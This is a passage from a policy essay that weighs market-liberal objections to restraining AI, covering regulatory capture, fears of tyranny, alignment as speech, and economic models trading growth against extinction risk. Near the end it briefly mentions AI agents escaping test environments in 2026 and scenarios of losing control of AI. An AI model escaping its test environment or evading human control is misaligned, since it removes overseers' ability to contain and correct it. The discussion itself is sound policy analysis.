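A government has to enforce compulsory insurance and any other restraint that companies don't adopt voluntarily. Many market liberals accept that AI carries some risk of catastrophe but reject premise 6 (restraint lowers the risk at an acceptable cost), because they think the government's new powers would do more harm than the AI. They fear that large companies will use the rules to keep out rivals, that a state able to stop AI everywhere could become a permanent tyranny, and that officials will end up choosing what AI systems value and say. These fears are reasons to oppose different policies, and a person can hold one without the others.

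### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle took a government job in 1976 reviewing proposed US regulations, and was surprised to find that companies sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they had no legal competition on Sundays.

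Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), added that the two groups want different things from the same law. Bootleggers want the bars shut but do not want anyone to drink less, so they care most about the details of a rule. In 1977 Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner western coal. The pollution was real and the environmentalists were sincere, but the eastern producers still profited from the rule at the expense of people who bought electricity.

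In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen calls people who sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone "Baptists", and calls chief executives "bootleggers" if they would make more money when the government protects a few approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, "even when the Baptists are right". His example is the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". He says the big banks turned the resulting law to their advantage and are now much larger.

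Andreessen also suspects that many people who study AI risk for a living are bootleggers. Alan Jacobs, in his notes on the essay, replies that one of Andreessen's examples of people "paid to attack AI" is a group of researchers who already worked at Stanford and who reported many benefits as well as dangers. Opponents of regulation can have financial motives too. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper from George Washington University, applies Yandle's theory to periods of deregulation and finds the pattern throughout. Andreessen's firm invests in the start-ups that AI rules would burden, so anyone who dismisses the warnings because of who profits from them should be equally suspicious of his reassurance.

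### The charge against Amodei's plan

David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture for more than a year. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he called the company's strategy "sophisticated" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation. By March 2026 his argument no longer depended on Anthropic's motive. MRC Free Speech America (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic might be acting from ideology, but that requiring Washington's permission to release a model would still create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome".

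Sacks made the same charge on 30 November, the day Amodei proposed his law. As VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he argued that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that would be too much for the makers of small custom models. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in sales spends 0.05 per cent of its sales on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million spends 40 per cent. Sacks does not think the danger is very great, and in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) he said the fear was "becoming a panic", but his argument about fixed costs does not depend on that view.

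A law can spare start-ups by exempting models trained with little computing power. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ operations because leading models use about 100 times as many. A higher threshold would reduce the burden on small companies, but VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. Developers also get more capability from the same amount of computing each year. A threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks might therefore miss some dangerous systems, so careful drafting can only partly solve the problem.

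Yandle's theory offers a better test of Amodei's plan than Amodei's motives do. Yandle lists several signs of capture, including rules that prescribe a particular technology and rules that are stricter for newcomers than for established firms. He also says that national industries prefer a uniform federal statute to the common law, the judge-made law behind most lawsuits, because judges are unpredictable and companies can't build a cartel around their decisions. Amodei's plan does fairly well on this last point, since it leaves room for state laws and lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes a passage saying that compliance should not protect a company from liability. The proposed waiting period would also burden the fastest developers most. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". He also said that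 the effect of regulation depends on its content, and Yandle would agree.

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but still sees a commercial advantage for Anthropic in the plan, which would make every competitor adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators embedded in each company could stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator who works beside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Banks have embedded supervisors too, but the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf therefore wants a stronger regulator, whereas Sacks uses the danger of capture to argue for less regulation.

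### Whether the companies invented the danger

Some critics go further than Sacks and say that AI companies made up the danger to get favourable rules or to advertise their products. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that people outside the companies are just as worried. Most of the AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed about extinction risk were academics with no company affiliation, and 72 per cent of those surveyed wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

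Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio turned to activism in 2023. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Financial interests alone would not easily explain these choices.

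Alexander also shows that Amodei was worried long before he had a company to promote. In October 2013, before OpenAI and Anthropic existed and when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky and others about the danger of superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told a podcast host that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate.

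This is convincing evidence that the companies did not invent the warnings. But it does not rebut Andreessen or Sacks's later argument, because both allow that some believers are sincere. An executive can honestly fear AI and still persuade himself that the safest rule is the one his company can most easily follow.

The danger is just as real when companies capture the rules meant to reduce it, however, and a captured rule may still do more good than harm. Yandle describes how the United States restricted logging in the early 1990s to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser limited logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the restrictions closed more than 5 million acres of federal forest to logging, and timber prices soared. Weyerhaeuser's profit in one quarter rose by 81 per cent, and the owls kept their forest. With AI, the benefit could be far larger. At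 $10 million a life, cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 is worth $8 trillion. A rule that achieved this might be worth having even if it gave the big companies an extra $100 billion a year, though its supporters would first have to show that it reduced the risk.

### Fear of catastrophe as a path to tyranny

Bryan Caplan worries about a totalitarian government that lasts. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book that Bostrom co-edited, he asked why past totalitarian governments had not. He argued, in a passage he posted on Econlib (2005), that such a regime survives only if each generation of leaders passes power to people who still believe in it. A regime that shuts out the rest of the world falls behind freer countries, but if it lets its future leaders see those countries, some of them stop believing in it. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, had travelled in Western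 Europe and Canada before he came to power and began to dismantle the Soviet system.

A totalitarian world government would avoid this problem because no freer country would exist. Caplan therefore considers any movement towards world government the great political danger. He thinks the great technological danger is anything that helps a regime secure loyal successors. In a later Econlib post (2008), he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for a thousand more. He was especially frightened that exaggerated fears of doomsday might persuade countries to unite under such a government. He concluded from the twentieth century that "moderation and inaction are underrated".

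Even a democratic world government would lack some of the usual protections. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an essay arguing that people could not escape its policies by moving to another country, and that voters would know even less about its work than about national politics.

A tyranny lasting a thousand years would count as an existential risk if it permanently ruined humanity's prospects, so anyone who takes extinction seriously should take Caplan seriously too. His 5 per cent risk is less alarming than it looks, because spread evenly over a thousand years it is about 0.05 per cent per decade, or one two-hundredth of Hubinger's estimate for extinction by AI. A treaty with real power over every country might raise Caplan's figure greatly, but he has not estimated by how much. He also admits that he has never lost sleep over this possibility.

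Caplan's theory also gives people who fear tyranny a reason to fear AI. A dictator could use AI to detect disloyal officials, or have a machine enforce his wishes after his death. Unlike a human successor, the machine would never have to be exposed to life in a freer country. If AI can solve the problem of succession, it is one of the technologies Caplan regards as most dangerous, and leaving every government free to develop it is not obviously safe.

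Peter Thiel, the libertarian investor who co-founded the surveillance and data-analysis company Palantir, has a religious version of this fear. In Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, he calls "one-world governance" people's default political answer to existential risks. He therefore expects the Antichrist, the deceiver who rules before the end of the world in Christian tradition, to gain power by warning of catastrophe. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures* (2025) quotes him on the method: "You talk about existential risk nonstop." Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) calls the lectures surprisingly libertarian.

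Thiel has since published two essays on the subject with Sam Wolfe in the religious journal First Things. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that Thiel describes the Antichrist as a benevolent administrator who speaks of safety and ethics, and activists such as Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as the Antichrist's unwitting helpers. Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere but objects that it ends the debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a rule with someone who thinks the rule serves the Antichrist. He adds that the Antichrist Thiel describes looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel.

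A simpler weakness of the argument is that a would-be tyrant and an honest scientist who had discovered an existential risk would both talk about it constantly, so the talk alone doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Their demands are better evidence, since a demand for permanent authority over every country is much more suspicious than a demand that companies publish their test results. A world government would also need surveillance tools like those Palantir sells.

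### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom set out the opposing case for surveillance. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, there would be 8,000 such people, and police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss 80.

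Bostrom argued that civilisation could survive a discovery like this only if governments could stop nearly all of these people in advance and make every country do the same. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He thought some technologies might leave people with a choice between intense surveillance and destruction, but he did not recommend building this system now and knew that it could help a tyrant.

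Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, and they need large data centres, so inspectors could enforce a ban by monitoring those buildings rather than ordinary people. Frontier AI is therefore not yet like the homemade bomb, but that may change. If better methods cut the number of chips needed for a given model by two-thirds every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than two in ten years. A permanent ban would then require inspectors to search people's homes, but a delay of a year or two would not, so someone who fears tyranny should object much more to the permanent ban. Without a ban, though, anyone could eventually build the model at home, and if it were dangerous enough, people would face the choice that Bostrom described.

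### How much power each restraint needs

| Restraint | What governments must be able to do | How they could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | Fine companies that hide test results or incidents | Publicise the failures of companies they dislike |
| Compulsory insurance | Stop uninsured companies from training models | Set requirements that only favoured companies can meet |
| Embedded evaluators | Send inspectors into a few companies | Pass trade secrets to a rival |
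| Waiting periods | Monitor how companies use new models internally | Give exemptions to political friends |
| Licences for frontier models | Forbid a release or a training run | Withhold a licence until a company changes its model's opinions |
| A treaty limiting large training runs | Inspect data centres in every major country and punish cheating | Spy on rivals, or exempt the strongest countries |
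| A permanent global ban | Search ever smaller computers and use force against countries that refuse | Keep the surveillance system and use it against critics |

Until recently, most advocates of caution asked for fairly mild measures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) lists transparency laws, chip export controls and the collection of jobs data, and says that governments have "grave powers" they usually shouldn't use in haste. His November plan goes much further and would let the government block a model. Yudkowsky goes further still and, as Dean Ball recounts, has argued that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that defy a global ban. Caplan's and Thiel's warnings apply quite well to Yudkowsky's proposal, but they have little bearing on a law that makes companies report accidents.

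A market liberal may answer that small powers tend to grow. When the United States introduced its modern income tax in 1913, the top rate was 7 per cent. By 1918, during the First World War, it was 77 per cent. This is a good reason to put an expiry date in any AI law and let courts review decisions. But emergencies also create new powers. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. If AI caused a disaster on that scale, frightened legislators would probably demand much more than Amodei has proposed. Anyone who fears that reaction has a reason to accept modest rules now, provided they make the disaster less likely.

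### Alignment as speech

Licences are especially worrying if officials can use them to control what a model says. Ball divides alignment into three questions: whether developers can make a system keep to a given set of values, what those values should be, and who should choose them. Solving the first, technical question would leave the other two unanswered. For example, an instruction to be nice to people gives little guidance to a robot guarding a children's hospital when armed attackers arrive. Because developers have to make philosophical and political choices, Ball concludes that alignment is "an expressive act" protected, like other speech, by the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

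This claim is narrower than the old libertarian slogan that code is speech. Ball does not consider building data centres, installing chips or running models efficiently for customers to be expression, so any objection he had to rules about them would rest on other grounds. A limit on the size of training runs could therefore be consistent with his argument. He mainly objects to a law that lets the government decide which models count as aligned.

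But safety testers sometimes have to judge a model's behaviour. They can check whether an agent breaks into other people's computers without forming an opinion about its politics, and freedom of speech has never included a right to hack. Checking whether a chatbot gives a fair account of immigration, however, requires a political judgment. A law that listed forbidden actions would give officials much less control over a model's values than one that told them to approve only "aligned" systems. Ball's argument is a good reason to write the first kind of law, but not to go without a law.

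He sees the US government's conduct in 2026 as confirming his fears. Early that year, the military wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might help a foreign enemy. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public.

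The dispute supports Ball's distrust of officials more than it supports his theory of alignment. The judge's reasoning concerned public criticism and would have protected a company in any industry. The government also didn't need an AI safety law to put pressure on Anthropic, because it could use its power as a customer and its authority over military suppliers. If it had also been able to refuse Anthropic a licence, the company might have had to give in. The experience of Amodei's own company shows why the power to block a model needs strict limits, and anyone who wants licences has to explain how the law would prevent this kind of pressure.

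### The danger of private rule

Anthropic's refusal can reassure classical liberals, because a private company stopped the state from using its technology to spy on citizens, but it can also alarm them, because the company was powerful enough to tell an army what it could do. Compact gives an extreme version of this second worry, warning that an unregulated industry might create a singleton, a single decision-maker for the whole world. Many people in the industry, influenced by Bostrom, believe they are building something that could govern the world.

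Ball had written that AI might one day carry out enough of the state's core functions to make "new architectures of civilization" possible. This prospect intrigued him as a classical liberal and frightened him as a conservative, because he distrusts top-down plans to remake the world, including libertarian ones. Compact replies that leaving the AI industry alone has itself become such a plan. A singleton run by a company would have the faults that the Cato Institute essay finds in world government, and its subjects might have no vote.

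Ball answers that a singleton is unlikely, but this gives him no reason to prefer private tyranny to public tyranny. If he came to think a singleton was likely, his fear of concentrated power would become a reason to restrain the companies.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on this judgement. Suppose narrow rules with an expiry date would prevent a quarter of the cases in which one company or machine takes permanent control, but add a 0.2 per cent risk of lasting state tyranny. A permanent global ban would prevent seven-eighths of those cases but add a 5 per cent risk. The table gives the approximate total chance of permanent tyranny under each policy, for people who start with different views of the danger.

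| No rules | Narrow rules | Permanent global ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 4% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 7.5% |

Someone who thinks like Ball belongs in the top row and, if tyranny is the only concern, should oppose even the narrow rules. Someone in the middle row should accept the narrow rules but reject the ban. In the bottom row, fear of tyranny is a reason to support the ban, even though the ban itself is quite dangerous. Counting the risk of extinction as well would strengthen the case for any restraint that reduced that risk.

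Who controls the AI also matters. A law that forbids governments to use AI for mass surveillance, or to replace soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order, restrains both AI and the state, so people who fear tyranny have good reason to support it. They should be most hostile to a plan that shuts down the private companies and moves their work into a single government laboratory. Such a plan would remove the companies' ability to refuse an order, as Anthropic did, and give the most powerful AI to a government that already has an army.

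## Economic models of growth against survival

Even a restraint that no government could abuse would delay cures and growth, so premise 6 (restraint lowers the risk without unacceptable losses) also depends on how much those losses matter compared with extinction. Several economists and philosophers have modelled this trade-off, with very different results. In one model, a benevolent planner refuses AI if it carries more than a 0.28 per cent risk of extinction. In another, people alive today can expect longer lives with AI even if the risk is 96 per cent. The results differ mostly because of different assumptions about how much extra consumption is worth to people who are already fairly well off and whether AI will make lives longer.

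### When to switch off a useful but dangerous AI

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built the simplest of these models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the model, a society runs an advanced AI for *T* years and then switches it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate *g*, and each year brings a chance *δ* (the hazard rate) that everyone dies. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of *e*ᵍᵀ, and the chance that humanity is still alive is *e*⁻ᵟᵀ.

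To compare the gain with the loss, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, the usual value of $10 million per life comes to $250,000 per year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption, a number Jones calls *v*.

One more year of AI raises consumption in every later year by *g*. It also brings a chance *δ* of losing all those later years, each of which is worth *v* years of consumption. The extra year is worthwhile as long as *δ* × *v* is less than *g*, so society should stop when

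*v* = *g*/*δ*

Population size and the rate at which people discount the future cancel out, because they affect the gain and the loss equally.

Suppose *g* is 10 per cent and *δ* is 1 per cent, so that *g*/*δ* is 10. Jones first assumes logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. In that case *v* starts at 6 and rises by 0.1 for each year of growth, and society should stop when

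6 + 0.1*T* = 10

This gives *T* = 40 years. By then, consumption is about 55 times its starting level, and the chance that everyone has died is 1 − *e*⁻⁰·⁴, or about 33 per cent.

Jones says he made up the hazard rates, and nobody knows the true value of *δ*. The model's answer changes from running the AI for 40 years to never switching it on if *δ* is doubled to 2 per cent, because *g*/*δ* is then 5, which is less than 6.

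The answer also differs between rich and poor. Someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American values a year of life at only about 3.7 years of consumption. Even at a hazard rate of 2 per cent, that person should want to run the AI for 13 years, while the average American should want it off at once. Extinction would kill them both, so they can't each choose how much risk to take.

This model overstates the benefit of AI by comparing it with no growth at all. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, adds ordinary growth and pauses for safety work, both of which weaken the case for accepting a high risk. As a rough calculation, if consumption would rise by 2 per cent a year anyway, another year of AI adds only 8 percentage points, and the ratio falls from 10 to 8. Extinction would also destroy a future made richer by ordinary growth, which adds 1 to the value of the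 years at stake for someone who discounts the future at 2 per cent a year. Society should then stop when *v* reaches 7, after 10 years instead of 40, having accepted a risk of about 10 per cent.

Pausing AI development may give safety research time to lower the hazard rate. Jones leaves this out but concedes that it may be best to delay AI until nobody can lower the risk any further. A coding error affected Houlden's original results on pauses, and the corrected results favor a pause in some cases.

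### Why cures count for more than riches

Logarithmic utility favors growth because enough extra wealth can make up for almost any risk. Most estimates suggest that extra consumption loses its value faster than logarithmic utility implies. Jones measures how fast with *γ*, the same risk aversion that links growth to interest rates, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When *γ* is 2, a year of life at today's average consumption scores 6 on Jones's scale of wellbeing and a year with infinite consumption scores only 7, so even infinite consumption would not justify much risk.

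Jones then builds a richer model in which society takes the whole risk once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year or immediately becomes infinite, and medical advances may double life expectancy to 200 years. The table compares the highest one-off risks that society should accept with the simpler model's results at a hazard rate of 1 per cent. The top row uses a *γ* of 1.01 for the one-off risks.

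| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Years before switching off | Risk accepted by then | One-off risk for 10% growth | One-off risk for infinite consumption | One-off risk for 10% growth and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, replacing fast growth with infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by about 2 percentage points, while doubling lifespans raises it by 24. Longer lives don't have the same diminishing returns as wealth, because they add more of what extinction would take away. A techno-optimist therefore has a stronger case for a large gamble if it rests on medical advances rather than cheaper goods.

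### A much stricter planner

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question and get a much stricter answer. The term "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes extinction or something equally bad. In their main example, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent, and a misaligned AI kills everyone immediately.

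| Risk aversion | Highest risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5, which fits most studies of how people behave. They conclude that the planner should refuse AI unless it is almost completely safe. If the AI were certain to destroy humanity eventually, the planner would accept it only if that happened at least 196 years after the AI took over.

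The fall from 45 to 0.28 per cent is suspiciously steep. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing at zero when consumption barely keeps a person alive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that much. Nobody could survive on a 47,000th of what an average person consumes. With risk aversion at 1.5, that ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's figure of six. Someone who consumes $40,000 a year would have to value one year of life at about $17 million.

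Putting Jones's six into the same formula raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent, or about 8 per cent if risk aversion is 2. Market liberals can therefore fairly reject the 0.28 per cent figure, but the corrected figures don't justify a race to build AI. Even a 16 per cent limit would rule out AI for anyone who shares Alexander's estimate that the risk is at least 20 per cent.

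James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, objected soon after the study appeared that its conclusions depend on assumptions about risk and the value of the future that nobody can prove (Pethokoukis 2025, *The economics of AI apocalypse*). The effect of that one starting value supports his objection. He also thinks the study gives too little weight to nuclear war, pandemics and other existing dangers that AI might help to prevent.

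In a 2026 revision, Growiec and Prettner answer that these dangers are far smaller. They suggest that humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years on average if natural disasters were the only threat, that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this to a tenth or a hundredth, and that AI without any guarantee of alignment would probably shorten it to decades. The last figure assumes that AI is extremely dangerous, which their critics deny. They also leave ordinary medical progress out of their main results, although Jones found that longer lives could justify much larger risks than growth could.

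### How much safety is worth buying

Governments could also fund safety research while companies kept building AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, first notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output in response to Covid, which threatened to kill roughly 0.3 per cent of its people. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade.

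If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country produces per person in a year. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending about 5 per cent of output a year to reduce it. Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he tries, even if nobody cares about future generations. According to Pethokoukis, the model's ideal level of spending is around 16 per cent, and the average across many scenarios is 8 per cent.

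These figures depend on how much the spending would reduce the risk. Klement on Investing's *Preventing the terminator scenario* reports that the ideal spending falls to 5.9 per cent of output if the measures reduce the risk by a fifth rather than a half. One per cent of American output is about $300 billion. At $10 million a life, and counting only Americans, a year of such spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 11,000. Nobody has shown that it would achieve even this small reduction. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and had around 400 people working on alignment in 2022. The field has grown since, but a government that suddenly offered it thousands of times as much money would run out of good researchers to fund long before it had spent the money.

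With logarithmic utility, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5 per cent of all consumption, every year for ever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This is less absurd than it sounds because consumption in their AI economy grows by 30 per cent a year, so it would return to its original level in about seven years. However, this means the planner is promising to spend wealth that does not exist yet.

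Techno-optimists have less reason to resist this proposal than any other, because it forbids nothing. Pethokoukis thinks a federally funded "moonshot" on AI safety might be justified. Strict libertarians would still object to funding the research through taxes, and Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for it.

### Hurrying through the dangerous years

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, argue that people who care about humanity's survival should usually want technology to advance faster. Jones's imaginary society is perfectly safe once it has switched off its AI, but they deny that any real society can make itself perfectly safe this way, because dangerous technologies already exist.

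If the hazard rate, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe, is plotted over time, a larger area under the curve means a smaller chance that humanity survives. If technology will eventually make the world safe, but only after a century in which the hazard rate is 1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through. If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the chance rises to about 61 per cent. If technology stops halfway, the danger continues until something kills everyone. If no safe period lies ahead, catastrophe is eventually certain however fast technology advances.

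Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect a safe period because people buy more safety as they get richer. An extra dollar of consumption matters less to a rich person, and their life is worth more to them. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the idea, that faster growth means people "value life more sooner". The danger would then follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising at first and later falling, as pollution has in many countries.

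In the model, the hazard rate is proportional to *A*ᵅ*x*ᵝ, where *A* is the most that current technology would let people consume and *x* is the share they actually consume, with the rest going to safety. *β* must be greater than *α*. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 2, a society that doubles its technology and consumes the same share as before doubles its hazard rate. If it instead keeps the amount it consumes constant and puts the rest into safety, the hazard rate halves.

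The optimistic result depends on a planner who makes this choice for the whole world. Competing AI companies differ from that planner because each bears only a small part of the damage it risks. Getting rich also takes time. If superintelligence is five years away and incomes grow by 3 per cent a year, people will be only 16 per cent richer when they have to decide how much safety to buy.

The result also holds only if all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and only the dangerous technology accelerates. A large enough acceleration then lowers the chance of long-term survival to zero. A company that uses AI mainly to build better AI may be closer to the counterexample than to the main model.

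According to a summary of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, Aschenbrenner's 2020 model ties risk to consumption, but the worst dangers plausibly come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model escapes this criticism because technology raises the hazard rate directly. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* asks whether hurrying still makes sense if the present is fairly safe and risk will peak at a very high level. In the model it does, because humanity has to pass through the peak at some point, though in reality people might use the safer years beforehand to lower it.

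### Danger from speed itself

Pethokoukis uses the model to argue against slowing AI. In *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, Please!, he compares progress to climbing a ladder with dangerous rungs. He argues that if making AI safe takes ten steps, it is better to climb them in five years than in twenty. That is good advice if the danger comes from time spent on the ladder, but some of it may come from taking each step. The table shows the total risk for three made-up ladders.

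| Source of the danger | Ten steps in 20 years | Ten steps in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every year on the ladder | 18% | 5% |
| 2% for every step, at any speed | 18% | 18% |
| 2% for a careful step, 5% for a hurried one | 18% | 40% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this. They say that if the danger comes from the advance itself, the effect of speeding up is ambiguous, though sensible policy widens the range of cases in which it helps. Their 2025 revision is also more cautious than the 2024 version, in which they called the conflict between growth and survival "typically illusory". They now say that the growth rate that minimises the risk is usually positive and may be high, and that there is no conflict below that rate. This leaves open whether growth of 30 per cent a year would exceed it.

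AI probably poses both kinds of danger. A published model that helps terrorists make a pathogen is dangerous every year it remains in use. The escapes of agents from test environments in 2026 look more like the danger of a new step, since they happened while companies were trying the agents out.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a scenario with a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI, with the danger divided equally between new steps and existing systems. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same figures to study pauses. A pause removes the danger from new steps, while the danger from existing systems continues but falls as researchers learn more. In one calculation, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later stage by about 0.36. If that year came before any of the danger, the total risk would fall from 75 to about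 39 per cent, not counting any risk during the pause. Nobody has measured how much a year of research achieves, and if it multiplied the hazard by 0.95, the risk would fall only to about 73 per cent.

### The people who die while others wait

Individuals are not safe during a pause either, because they grow old. Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work supplied much of the case for caution, makes this fact central to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the comparison of AI with Russian roulette and compares it instead with risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

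Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it cured ageing, they might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. With a risk *x* that AI kills everyone at once, launching it lengthens the average life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

and therefore if *x* is below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

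The 97 per cent figure applies to a choice between AI now and AI never. Hardly anyone has to make that choice, and Bostrom then asks how long people should wait if safety improves in the meantime. The best delay in his models is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon makes AI safe enough and slow progress isn't worth waiting for.

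About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of humanity. If superintelligence would eventually prevent all such deaths, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points to save more living people than it lost. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of a 10 per cent risk would need a year's research to cut it to below 9.2 per cent. Lifland expects Amodei's waiting period to cause a two-month delay, during which about 10 million people would die, so the required reduction is about 0.13 points. If AI prevented only half of all deaths, both required reductions would halve.

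Bostrom's own model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but about three times as many deaths as really occur, since most people are far from old age. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50 per cent, researchers can cut it by a tenth each year, and there is no discounting. With Bostrom's death rate, the best delay is about nine years, when the risk has fallen to just below 20 per cent. With the real death rate, the best delay is well over a decade.

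He also considers people who are reluctant to risk their lives. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, even though the average number of years is the same. Allowing for this reluctance makes the best delays somewhat longer. The old, the sick and the poor should generally want AI sooner than the young and comfortable, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours shorter delays.

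Bostrom often favours a pause late in development, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", so quoting his 97 per cent figure against a pause gives only part of his view. In many of his scenarios, developers should move quickly until they have a system ready to launch, then stop for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. Researchers can learn most at that point because they can finally test the actual system. Amodei gives much the same reason for slowing down now, so the two may differ mainly about how close developers are to that point. Bostrom also warns that a pause could drive research underground or into the military, or let chips and methods improve unused until AI leaps ahead when the pause ends.

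Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately counts only people who are already alive. In his forum post of the paper, he says he had also planned to analyse the risk to humanity as a whole, and that a full judgement would have to take account of it. A commenter on the paper complains that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that people will quote it anyway as a vague argument for acceleration.

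### How much the unborn count

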